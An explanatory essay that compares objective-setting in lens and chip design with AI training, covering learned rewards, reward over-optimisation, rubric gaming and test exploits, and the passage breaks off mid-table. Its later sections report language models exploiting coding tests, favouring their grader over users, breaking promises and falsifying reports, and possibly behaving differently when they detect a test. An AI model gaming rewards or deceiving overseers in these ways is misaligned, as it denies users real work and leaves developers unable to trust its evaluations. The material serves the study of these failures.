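Experienced designers have been wrong about what optimisers can find. Kuper and Harris (1993) report in *Global optimization for lens design* that many designers doubted that practical lens problems have more than one local optimum. Kuper and Harris say this doubt was often reasonable, but their test cases showed that other optima often exist. Dilworth recalls an older designer who insisted that nobody could correct a certain residual colour error without exotic materials such as calcite. Dilworth's program later corrected it in many cases by varying ordinary types of glass.

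In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland calls the generated parts "somewhat alien and weird", but says their stresses are almost ten times lower than in parts designed by an expert. He also says that the algorithms "do need a human eye", because they sometimes make structures too thin. He thus relies on human reviewers to notice thin members but not to judge unfamiliar shapes, although thickness is easier to measure.

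The best-documented NASA comparison concerns a bracket for a telescope called EXCITE. According to NASA slides, a senior design engineer spent two days improving his design using stress analysis, but none of the versions a workshop could make met the mass target. NASA (2024) reports that the software produced two designs in about an hour, both stiffer, stronger and easier to machine than his. The comparison covers only one bracket and comes from the group promoting the method, but it suggests that a reviewer who rejected the generated shapes for looking odd would have rejected the better design.

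The software also works so fast that people can review the finished results but hardly every step. In NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), McClelland estimates that human designers complete one iteration every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute.

A reviewer can also approve a good solution to the wrong problem. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had language models turn 50 written briefs into topology optimisation problems. Thirteen automatic rules checked each problem, for instance whether the supports would hold the part still. When the main model got tools for specifying geometry, it handled 44 briefs correctly, up from 37, but it also delivered more wrong problems as finished work. The tools had eliminated invalid geometry, such as zero-length cylinders, which is easy to spot. The remaining wrong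 problems all passed the rules.

Such mistakes are hard to see in the finished shape. A support may hold a part securely while blocking a movement that the engineer wanted to allow, and the optimiser will still return a sensible structure. Yang and Wang let the model query a program that held the intended answers. This corrected the remaining errors, although the model also sent queries about briefs that were already complete. Yang and Wang judged the results themselves, so even their count of correct problems depends on human review.

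None of this evidence measures how often experts reject good designs, and ordinary practice rarely reveals it. Building a lens exposes a mistaken approval, but a rejected lens doesn't get built, so a reviewer who rejects a good one may go on trusting the judgement that ruled it out. Lens designers can easily check some of these rejections by running a tolerance analysis on the lenses they dislike. When Thibault and colleagues did this for their evolved lens, the analysis supported the designer's suspicion of its shape.

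## Learning the objective from expert designs

Chip designers who move macros after the software has finished are applying requirements that nobody gave the software. *MAGE* (Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik, 2026) reports that this manual work takes days to weeks. Researchers have recently tried to bring this judgement into the search, either by writing designers' habits as rules in ordinary language or by training a program to infer them from finished layouts.

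### Six written rules

Kahng and colleagues list six principles that expert designers commonly follow but rarely formalise:

- Place macros along the boundary of the chip, so that the middle stays free for logic cells and wires.
- Stack macros of matching width or height in regular rows and columns.
- Turn each macro so that its pins face open space.
- Leave room around the chip's external connections.
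- Avoid pockets, which are gaps too small or narrow to hold logic cells.
- Keep the remaining open space compact and in one piece.

An engineer could turn each of these into a penalty term. MAGE instead gives them as written instructions to a vision-language model, a program that handles both text and images (here Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). It works as follows:

1. Starting from an existing layout, the model groups macros that belong to the same part of the circuit.
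2. It assigns each group a region of the chip, keeps strongly connected groups close together, and checks that the macros fit.
3. It arranges one group according to the rules, then copies, mirrors or rotates that arrangement for similar groups.
4. Scripts check overlap, spacing and pin access. The model also has to inspect a picture of the layout and list what it can see there. A visible fault sends the layout back even if it passed every script.
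5. A second instance of the model audits the layout without access to the earlier reasoning, which might have justified a mistake.

On one processor, the auditor found 158 places where macros were too close to the external connections. It suggested moving the lower macros up by 10 micrometres, which would fix all 158.

MAGE runs six versions of this process in parallel for six rounds. After each round, it ranks the layouts by the length of their wires, as planned by a fast router, and builds on the best three. The objective is therefore still wirelength, and the rules restrict which layouts are eligible. A full run takes ten hours on average and costs about $310.

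Kahng and colleagues then measured the finished wiring and timing:

| MAGE compared with | Designs | Wire length | Lateness of worst signal | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3 | 0.6% shorter | 18.3% less | 72.5% less |
| Commercial program, first release tested | 9 | 29.7% longer | 19.3% less | 70.0% less |
| Commercial program, second release tested | 9 | 29.7% longer | 11.1% less | 74.0% less |

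MAGE's layouts had better timing than the commercial ones despite much longer wires. The commercial program had packed macros into the middle of the chip and broken up the open space. Kahng and colleagues examined two of the processors and found that MAGE's layout of one delivered the clock signal sooner and more evenly, and that its layout of the other left the critical logic less crowded.

The six rules account for only part of this. MAGE also uses notes from earlier runs, which are grouped by design and include previously accepted layouts. Without the notes, total lateness rose from 32.7 to 60.2 nanoseconds on a processor called Ariane, worse than the human expert's 46.8. On BlackParrot it rose from 139.7 to 258.0, still better than the expert's 321.9. On two designs not used to develop the prompts or notes, MAGE reduced total lateness by 40 and 27 per cent compared with the commercial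 program. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 70 per cent in the main comparison.

### More human-like than the human

Kahng and colleagues also devised a score for how closely a layout resembles an expert's. It averages four measures, each between 0 and 1. One divides the area of each open region by the area of the smallest box around it, so an L-shaped region that fills three quarters of its box gets 0.75. Another measures notches, the steps in the outline of a block of macros.

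MAGE's layouts scored 6 per cent higher on this measure of human-likeness than the human expert's. The largest difference was in notches. MAGE stacks macros of uniform width, whereas an expert accepts a slightly uneven outline to gain something else, such as easier access to pins. The expert's layouts therefore score lower even when the unevenness is justified.

The human-likeness score also misses things that affect timing. Removing the notes from earlier runs made total lateness 84 per cent worse on average, but the score barely changed. Across all the layouts, higher scores correlated only weakly with better timing (0.38). Kahng and colleagues call the measures proxies, and MAGE does not maximise them. It treats most of the rules as checks to pass, so a layout gains nothing by exceeding them.

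Another system built on written rules, *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence of how much the rules contribute. The researchers removed a package containing both the placement rules and some scripts for running design tools. On square chips, the full system had better timing on only five of eight designs. On a chip twice as long as it was wide, removing the package raised one processor's total lateness from 0.08 to 2,650 nanoseconds. The rules seem to matter most where there is little room to recover from a poor arrangement.

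### From a finished layout to a reward

In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can write down enough of what experts know. They give avoiding notches as an example of something crucial but difficult to quantify. Kahng and colleagues published a formula for notches three months later, but the expert's lower score on it suggests that notches are indeed hard to quantify.

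Finished expert layouts, on the other hand, are easy to obtain. AlphaChip's designers wrote its reward by hand, but Chen and colleagues fit a reward model, a neural network that learns from examples how to score each move. They call the result an expert imitation model:

1. They unroll each finished layout into a sequence, as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time in a fixed order. A layout with 133 macros gives 133 moves, each with a record of the chip just before it. The expert need not have worked in that order.
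2. For each move, they pick another legal position for the same macro at random and assume that the expert's position is better.
3. They train the reward model to give the expert's position the higher score.
4. They train a placement program by reinforcement learning to make moves that score well.

In step 3, the training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(s, a_{\text{expert}}) - r(s, a_{\text{random}})\big) + \alpha r^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

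where r(s, a) is the reward for putting the next macro at position a when the chip is in state s. The term αr² keeps the rewards from growing too large. If the two positions get equal rewards, the first term is 0.69. If the expert's position leads by 3, the first term falls to 0.05, and a bigger lead hardly reduces it further. Once the model can tell expert moves from random ones, it therefore has little left to learn from these comparisons.

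This is learning from preferences. Chen and colleagues also tried learning from demonstrations, which uses the expert's moves without pairing each one with a random alternative. It looks for a reward that is high for the expert's moves and low for the moves that a learner would make:

$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

Here π is the learner's way of choosing moves, H(π) measures how varied its choices are, and ψ(r) again discourages extreme rewards. Training a reward and a learner against each other is unstable, so they use a method called IQ-Learn, which derives both from one function Q(s, a). This function estimates the long-term value of a move. The learner chooses moves in proportion to exp Q(s, a), and the reward is

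$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

where s′ is the state after the move and γ is a discount on the future. The sum covers every available position, but the positions that currently look best dominate it. The expert's move therefore has to compete with the learner's most tempting alternatives, while in the preference version it competes with random ones.

### Almost perfect accuracy and a worse layout

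Chen and colleagues collected 50 layouts, made with an expert's help, for each of two training chips, ariane133 and superblue1. To test a reward model, they gave it the expert's move along with several random legal moves and counted how often the expert's move scored highest. They also tested an untrained random model and the wirelength reward from an earlier program, MaskPlace.

| Chip | Random model | Wirelength reward | Demonstrations | Preferences |
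|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training) | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 (training) | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new, similar to ariane133) | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new, unlike superblue1) | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The preference version was almost perfect on the training chips and on a chip very similar to one of them. It did no better than the random model on the dissimilar chip, where the demonstration version still picked the expert's move 38 per cent of the time.

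High accuracy did not guarantee a good layout, even on a chip used in training. On ariane133, the layout from the preference version broke 59 design rules, compared with 18 for the demonstration version and 17 for the expert. Its wire length and total lateness were each about 3 per cent worse than the demonstration version's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned details specific to its examples.

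The test may also have been too easy. Most random positions for a macro are plainly bad, so a model could pass by learning, for example, that experts put macros next to an edge or another macro. A placement program in training soon stops making bad moves and has to choose between sensible ones, a choice the comparisons rarely covered. AlphaChip's proxy cost has a similar weakness, since it helps little in choosing among layouts that are already good.

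The results for superblue18 support this doubt about the test. The preference reward had matched the expert there no more often than chance, yet the program trained on it produced a layout with 5 per cent shorter wires and better timing than the demonstration version's. Accuracy against random moves therefore did not predict the better layout on either ariane133 or superblue18.

Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a model distinguished successful robot attempts from failed ones with more than 92 per cent accuracy, but training with its progress scores worked about half as well as the paper's main method. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on one set of prompts poorly predicted the results of training on another.

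### Results on unseen chips

Chen and colleagues reused the rewards from superblue1, without retraining them, on seven other chips from the same contest. The demonstration version did best overall. The average reductions they report for it refer to several different baselines:

| Demonstration version compared with | Wire length | Wire overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Preference version | 5.4% less | 73% less |
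| MaskPlace | 9.2% less | 80% less |
| EfficientPlace, a later learning-based program | 8.2% less | 43% less |
| DREAMPlace 4.1.0, a conventional program | 15.0% less | 93% less |

The comparison with MaskPlace is the most informative because both programs use the same network and training method but different rewards. The preference version also improved on MaskPlace, with wires 3.9 per cent shorter and 24 per cent less overflow. The overflow figures average the horizontal and vertical directions and don't show some failures. On superblue16, for example, the demonstration version had more than three times as much horizontal overflow as EfficientPlace. It also ranked third of the five programs on the lateness of the worst signal.

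A newer conventional program might beat all five. *See it to Place it* reports that, on the same family of chips, DREAMPlace 4.3.0 had an estimated wirelength 34 to 59 per cent below published figures for MaskPlace. Those are half-perimeter estimates, whereas Chen and colleagues measured routed wires, so the results are not directly comparable. But the gap is far larger than the 9 per cent improvement from the learned reward.

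The learned rewards did not quite reproduce the expert's results on the training chips either. Wires were 12 to 22 per cent longer than the expert's, and total lateness was 11 to 33 per cent higher.

### Beyond the examples

Examples cannot fully determine what an expert wants. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that many rewards fit an expert's behaviour equally well, even when that behaviour is known exactly. Suppose every example has its macros along the edge of a rectangular chip. The expert may want them near the edge, or may want the middle left open. Either preference would explain the examples, but the two can lead to different placements on an L-shaped chip, where one corner of the boundary points into the interior.

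An optimiser can turn such an ambiguity into a serious failure. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a person, using a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons between attempts. The reward ranked new pairs correctly 98 per cent of the time. In nearly all the examples the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further in that direction brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward rose as the signed difference between spoon and mouth fell, when it should have risen as the distance fell. Because a signed difference can go below zero, the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

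A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Yet the learned reward scored the first robot higher, at 277 against 124. The error resembles that of a weight-minimising program that returns plates of negative thickness, but this faulty formula was learned rather than written by a person, so nobody could spot the fault by reading it.

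Tien and colleagues did find the fault by measuring how the reward responded to each input, so a learned reward is not completely opaque. But someone has to suspect a problem first and then investigate it. An engineer can read a written rule before running anything and, as Li and colleagues point out, can correct or replace it without retraining the model.

Written rules also have gaps. Kahng and colleagues say that their six rules are not exhaustive, and Li and colleagues accept that their system inherits the "coverage and blind spots" of the principles its designers chose. A learned reward could in principle include a preference that no designer has put into words, but only if the preference shows in the data. Chen and colleagues' program chooses a grid position for each macro but not its orientation, so their reward cannot express the rule about pins facing open space.

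Rules and learned rewards also behave differently under heavy optimisation. A rule that sets a minimum channel width is satisfied once the channel is wide enough, but a learned reward has no such stopping point. The program will keep changing the layout to raise the reward, even when the result is unlike any layout the expert made. Legal limits on position keep a macro on the chip, but they do not ensure that the layout works.

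Making the bad examples more realistic might help. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models for robots, including one trained on successful attempts and artificially altered copies of them. All three gave high rewards to behaviour that people rejected. On tool-use tasks, their rankings matched people's only 52 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its match with people's rankings.

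Random macro positions are artificial failures of much the same kind. A real failure in chip design would be a layout that an optimiser produced and a designer rejected, perhaps after routing revealed its faults. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) describe the usual way of learning from preferences in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. It collects such examples continually by asking people to compare the program's recent attempts, and updates the reward as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues' method makes all its comparisons from the expert layouts beforehand. This saves the experts' time, but they can't correct the reward when the program starts producing layouts they would not have made.

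## What specifying an AI system's objective shares with design, and what it does not

Chen and colleagues trained a placement program on a learned reward, which is similar to how companies train language models. A language model first learns to imitate text. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward usually comes from one or more of three sources.

Developers can ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, then train a reward model to predict their choices. They can also check answers automatically, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running a program through a set of tests. Or they can write down what they want, either as general principles (a "constitution") or as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. For a rubric, another language model, the grader,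 decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

A rubric is a weighted sum, like a lens's merit function, and a set of tests is like a list of constraints. Either can leave out something its writers took for granted, and training will raise the score by sacrificing whatever is missing. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

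### When an omission is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about rewards that omit something people value. They assume the following:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The reward counts only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it counts.
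- The optimiser continues until the reward is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

Suppose people value two attributes, a and b, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is √a + √b, resources limit a + b to 100, and the reward is a alone. The world starts at a = 10 and b = 50, and the optimiser takes resources from b only when no unused resources remain.

| a (the reward) | b | True value |
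|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first there are 40 units to spare, so a can grow without reducing b, and people benefit from the incomplete reward. After a = 50, every further unit has to come from b. Because the square root flattens as it rises, people lose more from the fall in b than they gain from the rise in a. At a = 90, they lose about three times as much as they gain when another small amount moves from b to a. The reward increases steadily throughout, so people can't tell from it that the true value has peaked.

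The optimiser ends at b = 0 because, as long as any b is left, it can exchange some for more a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that whenever the process settles at a fixed point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Their main theorem is that the true value can be driven below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of true value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

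The square-root example does not meet the second condition. Because b stops at zero, the true value never falls below 10, and it drops below its starting value only when b is less than about 0.06. Suppose instead that b can become negative and that the true value is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ, so that each unit of b lost does twice as much harm as the one before. The optimiser then ends at a true value of about −1,000 if b can fall to −10, and about −1,000,000 if b can fall to −20.

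The first condition can fail too. If the true value is a + b, people lose nothing however many units move from one attribute to the other. The theorem therefore applies most clearly when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last, relative to the resources it requires.

Engineers often unintentionally limit a quantity that their objective omits. The 250 mm range limited the length of the quartet lens in this way, before a later search produced one 23 metres long. The objectives of AI systems may concern quantities with no such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its owners can easily measure advertising revenue but can hardly measure the community's well-being. In the researchers' simulation, rewarding any two of four such attributes raised the true value at first but eventually left it lower than at the start.

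They also describe two remedies that help in theory. The first is to require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes alone. In the example, b then stays at 50, a stops at 50, and the true value reaches its best possible level of 14.1. In general, this rule guarantees an improvement but not the best outcome. The second is for a person to revise the reward as the world changes, always rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, much as Dilworth repeatedly revised his zoom lens. This second remedy works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. If the optimiser might destroy resources for a tiny gain in reward, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

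*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable agents. It considers fixed rewards that score only outcomes, in settings where skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave people much worse off than doing nothing. Under these conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the model, an incompetent agent does little damage, and limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. The paper acknowledges that most documented reward hacking has been benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

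### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Over-optimisation means continuing to improve a proxy after the true goal has begun to get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early and influential attempt to measure it in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a small reward model and used the gold model to measure the true score.

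The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score of the chosen answer follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. With 1,000 answers d is about 2.4, and with 60,000 it is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

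Random error in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. If these errors vary as much as the true quality does, an answer that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. But Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary independent errors would only slow the rise in the true score, not make it fall. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

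More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Ignoring constants, going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 per cent. Letting the language model move further away does not help once K exceeds log M, and risks over-optimisation.

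The problem can occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

Rubrics are easier to read than a reward model, but training can over-optimise them too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, they also scored its answers to a separate set of questions with a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's kept climbing, to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its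 peak.

The stronger grader is also a language model and makes mistakes. If those mistakes changed during training, they could make its curve fall as the other rises. A constant bias would only shift the whole curve up or down. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers and found that they were becoming more alike and more like templates.

A misleading score can come from a poor grader or from an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by scoring the same work again with better graders, much as an engineer separates a faulty simulation from an incomplete problem statement. On medical questions, three stronger models at first unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that a weak grader had newly marked as met, and this share rose to 65 per cent during training. With a better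 grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Better grading did not fix the rubrics. When judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical questions. When the same judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
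|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent concerned whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. It is easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong or padded. This omission resembles the quartet organisers' failure to limit length. However, Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational and does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

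A legal model trained in *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 questions kept out of training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

### When passing the tests is not enough

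Software tests seem a firmer basis for a reward, because a program either passes or fails them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding models 30 large tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The models could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that tested the same features in combination. A program that met the written specification would pass both sets.

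Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it increased by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all of them had one.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes programs whose parts simply failed to work together. The gap is therefore a better measure of how much the visible tests overstate quality than of how often models cheat. Chip researchers had a similar surprise when they moved from a global router to a detailed one.

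Other benchmarks directly count exploits, cases where a model gets credit without doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the exploit rate ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts a known flaw into each of 21 games so that a program can detect whether a model exploits it. A model's exploit rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, even when the flaws were the same type. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 coding environments.

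The behaviour seems most common on the hardest problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every way of obtaining the answers from a coding environment, and nearly every model tested still tried to find them, mostly on the most difficult problems. These findings are consistent with the low exploit rates elsewhere, because Gui reports how many models made attempts that could not succeed, while an exploit rate is a share of runs.

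### Measuring a lens and testing a trained system

A finished lens is a fixed object, and its blur changes smoothly with the angle of the light. An inspector who measures the blur at 11° and 13° can estimate it well at 12°. More measurements reliably fill the gaps, as they did for Dilworth's zoom lens.

The situations a language model faces have no such order. Nobody knows which two questions a third lies between. The game results suggest that behaviour can differ a lot between settings that look alike to the people who built them.

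A trained system can also do the right thing by relying on a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes two well-known cases. A game-playing system received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right. A program that diagnosed pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In the game, running right and seeking the coin look the same until someone thinks to move the coin.

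Engineers have had this problem too. Even a fixed object can fail under conditions that nobody listed, as Ferrari and Sigmund showed with their buckling columns.

Engineers could do more with their understanding of the failure than AI developers can. Koiter's theory predicts roughly how much an imperfection of a given size will weaken a structure, across a whole class of structures. Gao's formulas also successfully predict average scores, but they don't identify the questions on which a model will go wrong, so a developer can't use them to write the missing test.

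### Factory errors and changes in use

Tolerance analysis works because a factory repeatedly makes the same kinds of error and can measure them. The typical size of these errors stays much the same whichever lens design the optimiser produces.

No such record exists for the future uses of an AI system. People bring new tasks to it, and developers connect it to new tools. Even a worst-case method needs a range for each error, and it is hard to say what range would cover "anything a user might ask".

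Optimising an AI system against a reward model also shifts the system's answers away from those the reward model learned from. The distance d in Gao's formula measures this shift. The harder developers optimise, the less reliably the reward model's original accuracy predicts its accuracy on the new answers.

The size of a simulation error depends on which designs the optimiser favours, as the checkerboards showed, whereas factory errors, such as an off-centre lens, do not depend on this. Errors in a reward model are much more like the checkerboard error. Tolerance analysis, which a developer might borrow from lens design, deals with factory errors, the easier kind.

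People outside AI also judge work by proxies. Chip designers do so routinely, but they can run the full test on a few finished layouts, and software developers can run hidden tests. For medical advice or legal argument, the final test is usually someone's opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues' three strong judges agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the experts often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

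### The inspector

A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and may respond to them, whereas a lens focuses light the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

The full study by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), examines how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The difficulty is that a model which serves its users and a model which serves its grader act identically as long as both want the same thing. Simply telling the model that they disagree does not work well, because it may suspect a test. The researchers instead changed its beliefs by further training:

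1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

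The measure is the difference in how often the first style appears between the two copies. If it appears in 80 per cent of programs when the grader is said to like it, and in 30 per cent when the users are said to, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The preferences need to be opposed because, in early trials with only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

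The researchers applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They tested three matters of coding style and several parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model favoured the grader over each of the other parties more strongly at later stages. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

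The researchers then tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

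According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The later model was more dishonest than the earlier one in one column and more honest in the other. A developer who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would conclude that training had improved it. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Two models that another group had trained to exploit coding tests showed larger gaps in the grader's favour than the original models did. For one, the average gap on a matter of style rose from 33 to 86 points. The method worked less well for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

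The o3 evidence comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of those tasks. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Because the stages had no safety training, the percentages do not apply to the o3 that the public used.

The chip placement contests are a partial parallel from engineering, since people and optimisers fitted layouts to whatever the organisers scored. A finished layout doesn't change when someone tests it differently, so a better router could expose the fault. But a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well on the better test too.

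On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic raises the same concern about its own audits, saying that the significance of a finding depends partly on whether the model would act the same way outside the audit. A lens inspector may measure the wrong thing, or test a lens meant for the cold in a warm room, but she doesn't have to hide that she is measuring, because a lens can't recognise an inspection and behave differently.

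## Engineering practices tried in AI training

Many methods that AI developers use to keep training directed at its intended goal resemble ones that engineers adopted after an optimiser produced a useless design. How well each method works in AI training depends largely on whether developers can measure what it is meant to control.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

The damping term in lens design discourages large changes to the current lens. Developers of language models often add a similar penalty during reinforcement learning. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, the reference model π₀, and train the new model π to maximise

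$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the weight on the penalty. After the model writes an answer, the program compares how probable that answer is under each model. If training has made it 7.4 times as probable, the logarithm of the ratio is 2, and with β = 0.1 the program subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers.

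Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty keeps the language model close to answers like those the reward model learned from, where the reward model should be most accurate. Because the reference model stays fixed, many small steps can't add up unnoticed, as they can with damping.

But the penalty is a weight, not a limit. In theory, the best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to

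$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, and one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often, and the other answer practically disappears. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse in models trained on automatically checked answers, and finds that neither the usual penalty nor two common alternatives prevent a model from settling on a few strategies.

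### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues show that when a reward has heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail even if the model has barely changed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error increases.

Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is wrong by more than t is 1/t³. Training then raises the frequency of answers with errors this large to one in t, and leaves the relative frequencies of all the others unchanged.

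| Error exceeds | Frequency before | Frequency after | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.5 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.5 | 0.00003 |

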